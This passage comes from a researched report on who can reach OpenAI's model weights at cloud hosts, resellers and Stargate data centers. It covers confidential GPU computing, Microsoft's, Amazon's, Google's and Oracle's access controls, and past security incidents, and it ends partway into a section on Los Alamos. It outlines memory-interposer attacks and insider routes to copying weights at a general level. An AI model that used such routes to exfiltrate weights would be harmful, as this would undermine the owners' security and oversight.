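The technology has since expanded from single chips to large groups, which leading models need because they don't fit on one chip. The NVIDIA B200 chips Asad and Grunseid used in their tests each have 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the one-terabyte model above would need at least six. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on three generations of the company's hardware, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. On Blackwell, NVIDIA protects up to eight GPUs together and encrypts the traffic between them. VentureBeat reported that a Rubin system announced in January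 2026 does this for a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors.

Outsiders still have trouble checking how NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing works, because the system is proprietary and lacks public specifications. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the design on Hopper chips from scattered sources.

The protection now slows inference only slightly. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. With it on, a model with 229 billion parameters produced about 1.5 percent less output on four GPUs and about 3 percent less on eight. These results are close to NVIDIA's claim of up to 98 percent of normal performance. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found the method workable on a single older chip, but warned operators to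 measure each model rather than assume a fixed slowdown.

Poor configuration can raise the loss to between 30 and 40 percent. Asad and Grunseid traced much of this to the encrypted channel that carries commands to the GPU, where each command took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a simplified test program, one step of text generation needed about 181 commands. Sending them one at a time made the protected machine 2.4 times slower than the unprotected one. Recording the whole step and sending it as a single package reduced the difference to 4 percent.

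The protected mode slows training more. On one machine with eight GPUs, training lost 10 to 13 percent of its speed, all from encrypting the traffic between chips. A company that trains a leading model links many such machines together, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder to protect. The protected mode also switches off some of the tools that engineers use to see where a program spends its time, because those tools could leak data. Researchers who change their code every day would miss them more than a team that runs one finished model.

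Confidential computing is easiest to justify for released models that serve customers. It is harder to justify for research clusters, which hold the unreleased weights.

### Someone with access to the memory slots

Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed that the protection works. Other researchers have found ways to break it, but these require physical access to the machine.

In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both place a device between a server's memory modules and their slots. TEE.fail records the encrypted traffic and infers secrets from its patterns, while Battering RAM makes two memory addresses point to the same physical location. Both work because current processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, as long as the key doesn't change. To fix this, manufacturers would have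 to change the processor's encryption hardware.

If the stolen secrets include a key that signs attestation reports, an attacker could also make an unprotected server look protected. The tenant's key server would then send that server the key to the weights.

*TEE Anchor* observes that well-guarded sites such as cloud companies' data centers resist these attacks better, because someone has to install the device. That security protects against intruders more than against the host, which employs or hires the guards and technicians. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that the design does not promise to stop attacks that require possession of the running machine. The design does not trust the host as operator of the hypervisor but does trust it as operator of the building, although the same company usually runs both. AMD has responded to BadRAM, an earlier attack of this family, with a memory check at startup,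 and the attestation report shows whether the machine completed it.

Confidential computing would still significantly limit who can reach the weights. Without it, an administrator with enough privileges might copy them remotely, perhaps in minutes. If it were in use, an attacker would have to enter a building with cameras and entry records, open a particular server, fit specialized equipment and get out again. A tenant might notice the server going offline, although machines in large clusters fail so often that one more outage would hardly stand out.

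### Whether OpenAI uses it

OpenAI does not say in any of the documents discussed here that it uses confidential computing. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption at rest and in transit but not in use. The list is explicitly non-exhaustive, so the omission doesn't prove that OpenAI lacks the technology. But OpenAI had singled out confidential computing two years earlier as a promising way to protect weights, so it would have been an obvious item to include.

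The documents about Astra are more suggestive but just as inconclusive. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models without explaining either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes increased security for Astra's checkpoints "using encryption and enhanced access controls". A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, often from partway through training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short version of the card, calls the measure "checkpoint encryption".

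"Enhanced model weight protections" probably means stronger encryption at rest, since a saved copy is a file in storage, perhaps with separate keys or fewer people allowed to use them. This could greatly improve protection against a host's administrator if OpenAI keeps the keys out of the host's reach, but the documents don't mention where the keys are. The phrase could also include confidential computing.

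Even if OpenAI uses confidential computing on NVIDIA's chips, it may not be able to use it on all others. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter by elsiejang1, reports that Google's own AI chips did not yet support it. The newsletter also notes that OpenAI made deals in October 2025 for chips from AMD and Broadcom, whose security designs differ from NVIDIA's. The Astra system card describes a test in which the model writes code for "OpenAI first-party hardware", but does not describe that hardware's security features.

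## Clouds that sell OpenAI models to their own customers

When OpenAI rents machines, it runs its own software on them, with its own sign-in rules and approvals. A cloud company that sells OpenAI's models to its own customers provides the software and access controls as well as the machines. The customer signs in with an account from the cloud company and sends a prompt to an address the company controls. The company's software checks the account, usually screens the prompt for signs of abuse, runs the model and records the usage for billing. OpenAI's AccessManager and its approvers are not involved.

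Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer OpenAI's models from their own platforms, though Google's service is still a limited test. Fried (2026) noted in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* that the Google agreement extended OpenAI's reach to customers of all three major US clouds.

Some other sellers only handle the sale. Oracle's US customers can buy access to OpenAI's own API through Oracle's marketplace, and AWS's marketplace sells ChatGPT Enterprise, which comes directly from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy* (Haranas, 2026). Neither sale requires the seller to have the model weights. The data company Snowflake offers GPT-6 Astra in a private preview "within the secure Snowflake perimeter", which could mean that it has a copy of the weights or that it passes requests to a larger cloud under contract.

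### Microsoft's Azure service

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Foundry, a part of Azure. Microsoft states in its data privacy documentation that it hosts these models in its own Azure environment and that they do not interact with any service OpenAI operates, such as ChatGPT or the OpenAI API. Requests therefore do not go to OpenAI, and the weights must be on machines that Microsoft controls.

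Microsoft probably has many copies of the weights. Customers who choose a "Global" deployment accept that Microsoft may process their prompts in any geography where it has deployed the model. Each of those places needs a copy of the weights and has its own technicians.

Microsoft also runs the safety systems. Its filters check prompts and answers as they pass through, and a separate system looks for patterns of abuse. When that system finds something, other AI models review a sample of the customer's traffic by default, and authorized Microsoft employees may also review it. These employees must use secure workstations, look up individual records by request number and get temporary approval from a team manager. Some customers are allowed to opt out of storage and human review, although automated checks may continue. OpenAI sees none of the prompts, so it depends on Microsoft to notice when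 a customer misuses a model.

All of these rules protect prompts. The same documentation covers model files only where a customer has fine-tuned a model. The fine-tuned version is available only to that customer, and Microsoft encrypts it in storage when it is not deployed. Microsoft makes no equivalent statement there about OpenAI's base model, which is far more valuable.

A service operator may also need a model's weights before the model is released. When Microsoft announced GPT-6 Astra on Foundry, it wrote that OpenAI "plans to publish" safety evaluations in its launch materials. Microsoft had evidently prepared the service before OpenAI finished launching the model, so it must have had the unreleased weights, perhaps only for a few days.

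### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon's position was different in February 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft stated that Azure would host any "stateless" API calls resulting from OpenAI's work with Amazon. (A stateless API keeps no memory between requests, so each request has to include the whole conversation.) Amazon could have sold such a service, but Microsoft's machines would have done the inference.

The contract change of April 27 removed that restriction. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced a preview on Bedrock and described its coding tool, Codex, as using models "served directly from Amazon Bedrock". Amazon offered GPT-5.4 in the preview immediately, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). Preparing a leading model for a new platform normally takes much longer than a day, so Amazon probably had the weights before the companies announced the change.

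AWS's *Data protection* explains how Bedrock stores the models it sells. AWS has a separate "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in each region. After a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" (a complete duplicate) of the developer's inference and training software in that account. This description covers all developers on Bedrock and mentions software rather than weights, but the account would also need the weights to answer prompts.

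Developers cannot enter the AWS accounts that contain their models or see Bedrock's logs. AWS designed this rule to keep customers' prompts away from developers, and it does that well. But it also means that OpenAI has to rely on AWS to tell it who has accessed the weights in these accounts, unless a private contract gives it another way to check.

OpenAI's models run on Mantle, Bedrock's newer inference system. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, no AWS operator can sign in to the machines that run it. AWS has left out the usual tools for remote sessions, such as Secure Shell and serial consoles, and software updates need a valid signature before they can run. AWS calls this design "zero operator access". OpenAI's own guide uses the term to mean that operators can't sign in to the machines or read customer data.

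AWS presents this as protection for customers' data, but it also protects weights, because an engineer who cannot open a session on a machine will find it hard to copy a file from it. AWS mentions weights directly in one sentence, where it says that attestation (signed proof of what software a machine has loaded) backs the services in Mantle that handle them.

However, AWS doesn't describe any role for OpenAI in checking that proof or in holding the key that decrypts the weights. Amazon designs the security hardware, writes the software and approves the updates. Mantle therefore protects strongly against a single dishonest operator but much less against a group that controls what AWS signs. The published design also starts with machines that are already running, so it doesn't cover who can reach the weights after they are delivered but before Mantle loads them.

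AWS similarly promises tenants who rent its ordinary cloud machines that nobody can log in to the underlying servers or read a tenant's memory, and that even its most privileged operators must use a limited set of logged commands that give no access to customer data. If OpenAI rents these machines for its own work, it is the customer and its weights are customer data. On Bedrock, the customer is whoever sends the prompts and OpenAI is a supplier, and AWS has published no promise that clearly covers the weights there. The barrier may be much the same in practice, because Mantle builds on the same technology.

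AWS has almost completely replaced OpenAI in monitoring for abuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that if an automated classifier flags traffic to OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps that traffic for up to 30 days and runs further automated checks on it. For two of Anthropic's models, AWS keeps all traffic and allows its own staff to review what the classifier flags. AWS lists no general human review for OpenAI's models, but it may move an image that appears to show child sexual abuse out of the protected environment and inspect it. An older Bedrock setting permitted sharing content with model developers, but AWS's *Data retention* calls it a legacy setting and states that AWS now shares no content with them.

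Bedrock now offers some models that OpenAI does not sell to everyone. In August 2026, Amazon (2026) made GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity, available to eligible customers. OpenAI (2026) announced on December 1 that the model's successor, GPT-6 Cyber, was available on Bedrock too. OpenAI vets customers to control who may use these models, but vetting does not stop someone inside AWS who can access the model weights. The gaps in the published design therefore matter more for these models than for an ordinary chatbot.

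### Google Cloud

Google's offering is the newest and the least documented. The preview's three models are GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Companies that Google has approved may use them in development and internal tests but not in products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). OpenAI had expected general availability within weeks of the October announcement. On November 20, Haranas quoted its partnerships chief, Colleen Kapase, describing "a few pilots with a few customers".

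The weights are almost certainly on Google's machines. Google says the models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure behind isolated gateways, and Pogorelec reports that Google Cloud processes the requests customers send from Codex.

Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Google has disclosed who operates the OpenAI service on Google Cloud day to day. In the same week, Anthropic launched a version of its Claude models on Google Cloud that Anthropic runs itself. If OpenAI has a similar arrangement, Google is closer to a host than to a service operator. But Google is probably the operator, because OpenAI describes the integration as relying on Google Cloud's built-in access controls and data governance, and Google Cloud generally offers partners' models as a managed service at its own addresses.

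Google promises that prompts and answers will stay within boundaries the customer sets and that it will not use them to train foundation models. Like Amazon's and Microsoft's promises, these protect the customer but would not stop Google, which competes with OpenAI, from studying OpenAI's weights. The contract between the two companies very probably forbids that, but its terms are private.

Google has also announced that "Confidential Compute" is coming soon, but it has not explained whether this will protect the weights as well as the prompts. For now, the preview runs without Confidential Compute.

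The table compares what the three companies have disclosed.

| | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the models run | Microsoft's Azure environment | Accounts that AWS owns and OpenAI cannot enter | Dedicated Google infrastructure |
| Who may see prompts | Authorized Microsoft reviewers, mainly for flagged content | No AWS staff, except for suspected child abuse images | Not disclosed |
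| Who checks for abuse | Microsoft | AWS | Not disclosed |
| Does OpenAI receive prompts? | No | No | Not disclosed |
| Published limits on staff access to OpenAI's weights | None in the service's privacy documentation | No explicit promise, but staff cannot sign in to the machines that run the models | None |

### Microsoft's rules for frontier models

Microsoft has published rules about weights in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025. (OpenAI later used the same name for a document of its own.) The framework covers models that might help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, or that might act dangerously on their own.

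If Microsoft rates a model as high-risk, the framework calls for defenses against insiders and most criminal groups. Microsoft is to encrypt the weights and let only core research, safety and security teams access those of its most capable models. For models rated critical, the next level up, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network. Microsoft acknowledged that security practices for that level needed more work.

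These are the right kinds of measures, and the framework is unusual in treating a cloud company's own employees as a threat. But Microsoft wrote it mainly for its own models, so it is unclear how far the rules apply to OpenAI's. It also doesn't explain how Microsoft can restrict access to a few teams while running a commercial service. The engineers who maintain Azure's storage and servers aren't on the research or safety teams, but some may have access to the machines that hold the weights.

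### The joint safety board and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint deployment safety board to review new models for major risks before either company released them. In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Microsoft had bypassed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told him that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in late 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March 2023. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first.

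Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though he said it approved them later.

The case shows that Microsoft could give the public access to an unreleased OpenAI model without the joint review that was supposed to come first. No one has suggested that Microsoft stole the model or lacked a license to use it. The board relied on Microsoft to submit its plans and had no technical means of blocking a test that Microsoft didn't mention. The initial denial also shows that a company's first account of what its own teams have done may be wrong. None of the published contract terms from 2025 and 2026 gives the board a role, so outsiders can't tell whether it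 still reviews Microsoft's use of new models.

### Stolen signing keys

Microsoft's general security record matters for OpenAI's weights because the security of a model on Azure depends on Azure's own controls. The most detailed official criticism of those controls came from the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major intrusions. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a group linked to China's government broke into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

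The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens, so they could forge tokens without knowing anyone's password. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government mailboxes too. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". It also criticized Microsoft for waiting months to correct a public statement about how the theft had probably happened.

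These attackers were outsiders, and they took email rather than AI models, but the case shows a limit on how well a tenant can protect itself. If Azure accepts a forged token for an account that has permission at the time, OpenAI's rule requiring several approvers does not help. Anyone who controls the host's signing keys, whether a hacker or an employee, could in principle impersonate the tenant's staff.

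Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee in June 2024 that the company took responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. It also moved the signing keys for its main identity services into dedicated hardware that replaces the keys automatically, which directly addresses the 2023 failure.

### Digital escorts

In the other case, ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (2025) revealed how Microsoft had maintained US military cloud systems for nearly a decade. Government rules kept foreign engineers from handling sensitive data directly, so Microsoft hired Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, to enter commands for its engineers in China and other countries.

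Many of the escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. An engineer described a job and supplied the commands, and the escort typed them in, often unable to judge what the commands did. One escort told ProPublica that they trusted the work was not malicious but could not really tell.

Microsoft replied that it had followed the government's requirements and that its engineers abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems. It said it also had other safeguards, including an internal review of requests. Within days of the article, Microsoft announced that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud. The department ordered a review and later sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern.

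ProPublica did not report any misuse of the escort program or connect it with OpenAI. The program is relevant to OpenAI because it shows how Microsoft staffs its cloud. OpenAI built the research systems it described in 2024 on Azure, apparently on the commercial version, where the military's citizenship rules do not apply. Microsoft would not have needed escorts there, and engineers in many countries may have worked on those systems directly, subject to Microsoft's ordinary approvals and logs. The change Microsoft announced in July 2025 covered the Defense Department's cloud, not the commercial one.

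## Oracle and the other companies behind the Stargate data centers

OpenAI trained at least two of its recent leading models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on machines that Oracle runs near Abilene, Texas. The Abilene campus is the first Stargate site, and several companies that work there have no license to OpenAI's models.

### What Stargate is

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025. Data Center Dynamics described it as a joint venture of those three companies and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. OpenAI committed to securing 10 gigawatts of US data center capacity, at a cost of $500 billion. One gigawatt is roughly the electricity demand of a million homes.

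OpenAI has since used the name "Stargate" more loosely. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) calls it the company's "overarching AI infrastructure platform" and includes partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud company CoreWeave under the name. Microsoft also provides cloud services through it. An outsider therefore can't tell from the name who owns or runs the machines at a particular site.

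Much of Stargate has not been built yet. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced in April that the company had passed its 10-gigawatt goal, but that figure includes capacity that is secured and not yet built. In the same month, *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the US sites by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that 0.6 gigawatts were running, all at Abilene.

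### Who does what at Abilene

Lancium owns the land and the electrical infrastructure, according to Baxtel's industry directory entry *Lancium*. Crusoe, which builds data centers, leases the land and has put up eight buildings on it. Crusoe (2025) announced that it was funding them through a $15 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. The venture probably owns the buildings.

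Commercial Observer's *Crusoe, Blue Owl, Primary Digital Form $3.4B JV for Data Center Project* reported that an unnamed "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant" had leased all of the project's first phase. The tenant was almost certainly Oracle. According to Data Center Dynamics, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that Oracle was responsible for sourcing and operating the supercomputer at Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips. OpenAI rents the computers from Oracle.

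Published accounts differ on who runs the buildings. Commercial Observer names Crusoe, while Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) says Oracle operates them. Most likely, Crusoe manages the power and cooling and Oracle manages the computers. Crusoe's workers may still get close to the servers, because the cooling system pipes liquid directly to the chips.

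The last column of this table is an inference from each company's role.

| Role at Abilene | Company | Access the role probably requires |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the land and electrical infrastructure | Lancium | Grounds and electrical equipment |
| Funds the buildings | Crusoe, Blue Owl, Primary Digital Infrastructure | None from day to day |
| Built the buildings and probably maintains them | Crusoe | Power and cooling equipment, some of it beside the servers |
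| Owns and runs the servers | Oracle | Servers, firmware and network |
| Rents the servers | OpenAI | Its own software, accounts and weights |

Oracle may not own every server at its AI sites. It told investors that customers in some of its large AI contracts had prepaid for the chips or had bought them and supplied them to Oracle. These arrangements covered $75 billion of hardware. If OpenAI supplied some of the chips in its data centers, it would have a stronger legal claim to those machines, but Oracle's staff would still operate them.

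### When OpenAI's weights reached the site

Oracle began delivering racks of NVIDIA's GB200 chips to Abilene in June 2025. On July 22, OpenAI announced that it had recently begun running "early training and inference workloads" there. Training and inference both normally put a model's weights on the machines, so OpenAI's weights were very probably at Abilene by July 2025. Engineers sometimes test a new cluster with meaningless numbers in place of real weights, but OpenAI wrote that it was using the capacity for its next-generation research.

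A fact sheet from Oracle (2025) supports that date. Oracle says OpenAI's workloads went live less than a year after construction began, and Crusoe says construction began in June 2024.

When Oracle wrote the fact sheet in September 2025, one building was running, work continued on the other seven, and more than 6,400 construction workers were on the campus every day. *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. 'Stargate' datacenters* (Goldman, 2025) describes a press event that month at which guides led journalists through halls full of GPUs. Far more people came near OpenAI's servers than would at an ordinary working data center, though most of the builders had no reason to enter the finished building and a visitor on a tour can't copy a weights file. Oracle's fact sheet does not explain how the site kept people away from the servers.

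Training models at a site matters more than running inference, because training puts unreleased weights there. OpenAI confirmed in April 2026 that it had trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene. In September, Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors that GPT-6 Astra "was trained at our site in Abilene", according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*.

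In August 2026, OpenAI imposed its strictest safeguards on its Astra model. Astra's weights were on machines run by Oracle before any customer could use the model. The safeguards must have covered the work at Abilene, but OpenAI hasn't explained what they required of Oracle.

### Abilene in late 2026 and the other US campuses

By September 10, 2026, Oracle had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings to OpenAI, with 618 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November 1, which would bring the total to 824 megawatts. It based that date on a comparison of satellite images of the buildings at similar stages. The date may be too early, since on November 20 Oracle still described construction as close to completion, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026).

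Oracle and OpenAI had also planned a 600-megawatt expansion beside the campus, but dropped it in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* records that Microsoft took the site instead. Crusoe is therefore building for Microsoft next to the machines OpenAI uses to train its models.

Six more US campuses are under development. Each has a developer that builds the site and, in most cases, will lease it to Oracle.

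| Site | Developer | Expected owner of the hardware | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | First racks due within weeks (November 2026) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | Foundations (April 2026) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | Foundations (April 2026) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | Foundations (April 2026) |
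| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy, a SoftBank company | SoftBank | First building's frame and roof going up (April 2026) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | SoftBank | Some land cleared (April 2026) |

The ownership column comes from Epoch AI's April survey, which relied on announcements from 2025. Shackelford is likely to be the next Oracle site to receive weights. It had no power for computers in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. Like Crusoe at Abilene, Vantage controls the building there but has no evident need to log in to the servers.

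SoftBank's sites may work differently from Oracle's. Epoch AI reports that SB Energy is building and operating the Milam County site but doesn't identify who will run the servers. If OpenAI runs them, it will control the firmware and the management network, which Oracle normally controls at Abilene. SoftBank's staff would then have physical access to the servers but little technical ability to read the weights. If SoftBank or a cloud company runs them, OpenAI will depend on that company's administrators much as it depends on Oracle's.

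In August, Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* on a single lease that matches OpenAI's original capacity goal for all of Stargate. A company that leases buildings, rather than renting computers from a cloud provider, can often choose its own servers and the people who run them.

### What Oracle publishes about its staff's access

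Oracle's cloud offers both virtual machines and bare-metal servers, and Oracle hasn't said which OpenAI uses at Abilene. Bare metal is more likely, since Oracle normally rents out its large GPU clusters that way.

Customers run only the software they choose on these servers, and Oracle's *Cloud Compute FAQ* says "There is no Oracle applied software on your instance". An Oracle engineer therefore has no hypervisor or ready-made account on the machine.

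Oracle keeps control of the systems beneath its customers' software. Oracle says it designs the servers' circuit boards and the firmware that starts and manages them. It has moved its network controls off the server and onto a separate card, so that a customer who takes over a machine can't use it to attack other customers. Special hardware reinstalls the firmware before Oracle gives the machine to another customer.

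These measures protect Oracle and its other customers from whoever is renting the machine, but they do less to protect the renter from Oracle, because Oracle's engineers write and approve the firmware. A dishonest engineer with the right privileges could in principle install a version that copies data from memory.

Someone could also get the weights through the network. Oracle (2025) says the network at Abilene can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs across several data centers. When a model is too large for one chip, the machines training it constantly exchange numbers from which someone could reconstruct some or all of the weights. Oracle supplies the network that carries this traffic, so an Oracle network engineer might be able to record the traffic if OpenAI doesn't encrypt it, although the volume would make a full recording hard to store and hide.

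Oracle says it offers confidential computing on some bare-metal servers, using an AMD processor feature that encrypts main memory. That feature can't protect the GB200 racks at Abilene, because their main processors are NVIDIA's. The Vera Rubin racks due at Shackelford are better suited to confidential computing, since NVIDIA designed that generation to protect a whole rack of GPUs at once. Oracle discussed those racks' quality and performance in September but didn't say whether OpenAI would use the protection.

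Oracle has a strong system for controlling its own staff's access, called Operator Access Control, but it built the system for its Exadata database machines, not for the Stargate data centers. Oracle's employees have no standing accounts on the Exadata machines (Oracle, 2026). An employee who needs to fix something must ask the customer, who can approve or refuse. If the customer approves, the employee gets a temporary account with limited privileges, and the customer receives a record of every command and keystroke.

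OpenAI would benefit from similar control over the management network and firmware at Abilene. Oracle may have agreed to this privately. The public description covers only database machines, but it shows that Oracle knows how to give a customer a veto over its staff.

Oracle also tells customers in its general documentation that it is solely responsible for the physical security of its data centers, while customers are responsible for their own software, data and accounts. At Abilene, Oracle must rely on Crusoe for some of that security, because Crusoe's workers maintain the building. The terms on which the two companies screen and supervise these workers are not public.

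Most of what Oracle has published about Stargate concerns the local economy. The September 2025 fact sheet covers jobs, water, electricity, taxes and construction dates, but not model weights or who may enter the server halls. It lists nearly 1,700 permanent jobs at Abilene and the expansion that was then planned, and more than 1,600 at Shackelford. These figures give a rough idea of how many people will have some physical access, though many of them will never touch a server. The figures may be high, since Oracle promised more than 1,500 jobs in Doña Ana County but Goldman found only 800 in a county presentation.

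Oracle's *Abilene, Texas Data Center* invites local people to apply for technical jobs and advertises a paid trainee program for newcomers. Training technicians on the job is common, but it means that some of the people who repair the machines holding OpenAI's model weights may be new to the industry.

### OpenAI's plans for data-center security

OpenAI's *Data Center Security Technical Lead* (2025), a job advertisement dated July 9, shows how the company hopes to address these risks. It sought someone to lead security across OpenAI's "rapidly expanding datacenter footprint". The work would include hardware that can prove it is genuine, isolated areas for sensitive workloads, and "insider-risk countermeasures tuned for persistent, well‑resourced adversaries". Applicants needed experience defending against attackers who get physically close to the machines.

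OpenAI posted this job advertisement in the same month that it announced its first workloads at Abilene. The advertisement isn't evidence that any of these defenses existed when the first weights arrived. OpenAI may already have had a capable team there, though, because companies often hire a leader for work that is under way.

An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, lists controls on firmware and on the small management computers inside servers, and gives "checkpoint encryption" as an example of a high-impact project. OpenAI later reported that it had encrypted Astra's checkpoints, so it carried out at least that project. The advertisement also lists insider threats but doesn't specify whether the insiders are OpenAI's employees, its hosts' employees or both. Firmware controls would be useful mainly against people who work on the systems beneath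 OpenAI's software, and at a rented site most of those people work for the host.

### Oracle's security incidents in 2025

In March 2025, a hacker offered to sell about six million records supposedly taken from the login servers of Oracle's cloud. Oracle denied that anyone had breached Oracle Cloud, but several companies told reporters that samples of their data were genuine. In April, Oracle told customers that a hacker had taken user names from two obsolete servers that had never been part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), its current cloud. It said the hacker had not obtained usable passwords or entered any customer's OCI systems.

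Security researchers complained that the denial relied on a narrow meaning of "Oracle Cloud", because Oracle had also sold the older service as a cloud. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, advised organizations that might be affected to reset their passwords and check their software for stored login details.

Stargate's Abilene campus runs on OCI, and Oracle had not yet delivered any GB200 racks there in March. OpenAI had been using OCI elsewhere since 2024, under an arrangement with Microsoft, but there is no public evidence that the hacker reached OpenAI's systems. The incident is more useful as an example of how Oracle communicates. A tenant relying on the first denial would have waited weeks to learn that an intruder had been in some of Oracle's servers.

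Oracle had two other serious incidents that year, and neither is known to have affected OpenAI's weights. Its medical records business, Oracle Health, told hospitals that someone had copied patient data from old servers not yet moved to Oracle's cloud. Later in the year, an extortion group exploited a flaw in E-Business Suite, software that companies use for tasks such as accounting. Oracle at first pointed customers to fixes it had issued in July, then released an emergency patch in October for a flaw those fixes had not covered.

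### CoreWeave

CoreWeave rents out GPUs for AI and, like Oracle, leases many of the buildings it uses. It signed a contract with OpenAI in March 2025 and expanded it twice that year, to a total of up to $22.4 billion. CoreWeave said the second expansion would support training OpenAI's most advanced next-generation models. If OpenAI has used the capacity that way, CoreWeave's machines have held unreleased weights too.

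CoreWeave runs customers' work on bare metal, so its staff are probably in much the same position as Oracle's. OpenAI (2025) counted "ongoing projects with CoreWeave" toward Stargate's capacity but did not list their locations. Outsiders therefore know less about where CoreWeave might keep OpenAI's weights than about where Oracle might.

### Sites abroad

OpenAI has also announced Stargate projects in other countries, mostly through its OpenAI for Countries program. Under that program, it promises that no one will get access to its weights without its approval. The largest early project is in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. According to the May 2025 announcement, G42, a technology group chaired by the country's national security adviser, would build a one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

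The work there is divided much as it is at Abilene, with G42 in Crusoe's role. But G42 is a landlord with close ties to a foreign government, so it poses a different kind of risk from a Texas developer. The government could pressure local technicians or change the laws that apply to the site, and OpenAI would have to rely on local police and courts if something went wrong.

In Norway, the British cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker planned a data center near Narvik as equal partners. OpenAI said in July 2025 that it intended to be one of the first customers. Such plans to rent capacity can change, as the canceled expansion at Abilene shows. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a British project with Nscale for uses that require computing to take place in the United Kingdom.

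Whether these sites receive weights depends on whether they open and what OpenAI does there. A data center that runs OpenAI's models for local customers would need the weights of released models but not unreleased ones. The announcements emphasize serving local users more than training, so unreleased weights are less likely to go abroad than to Abilene, though the announcements don't rule it out.

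US export law affects these projects mainly through the chips. A company needs a license from the Commerce Department to send advanced AI chips to the Emirates, and the department can attach security conditions. In November 2025 it authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Conditions on who may enter a building or use the chips also partly protect any weights stored there.

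In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a license to export the closed weights of very large models, with exceptions for a group of close allies that included Norway but not the Emirates. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. OpenAI therefore did not face that general requirement when it planned its foreign sites, but the department can still notify a company that it needs a license for a particular export.

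## OpenAI models on a Los Alamos supercomputer

Los Alamos National Laboratory runs an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer, Venado, for scientists at three nuclear weapons laboratories. It doesn't rent computers to OpenAI or sell OpenAI's models. The Energy Department owns Los Alamos, and the contractor Triad National Security manages it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

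### The January 2025 agreement

OpenAI and Los Alamos had worked together before. In July 2024 they began a joint project on the safe use of AI in biology, according to a timeline in OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”*. That October the laboratory published a report on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering).

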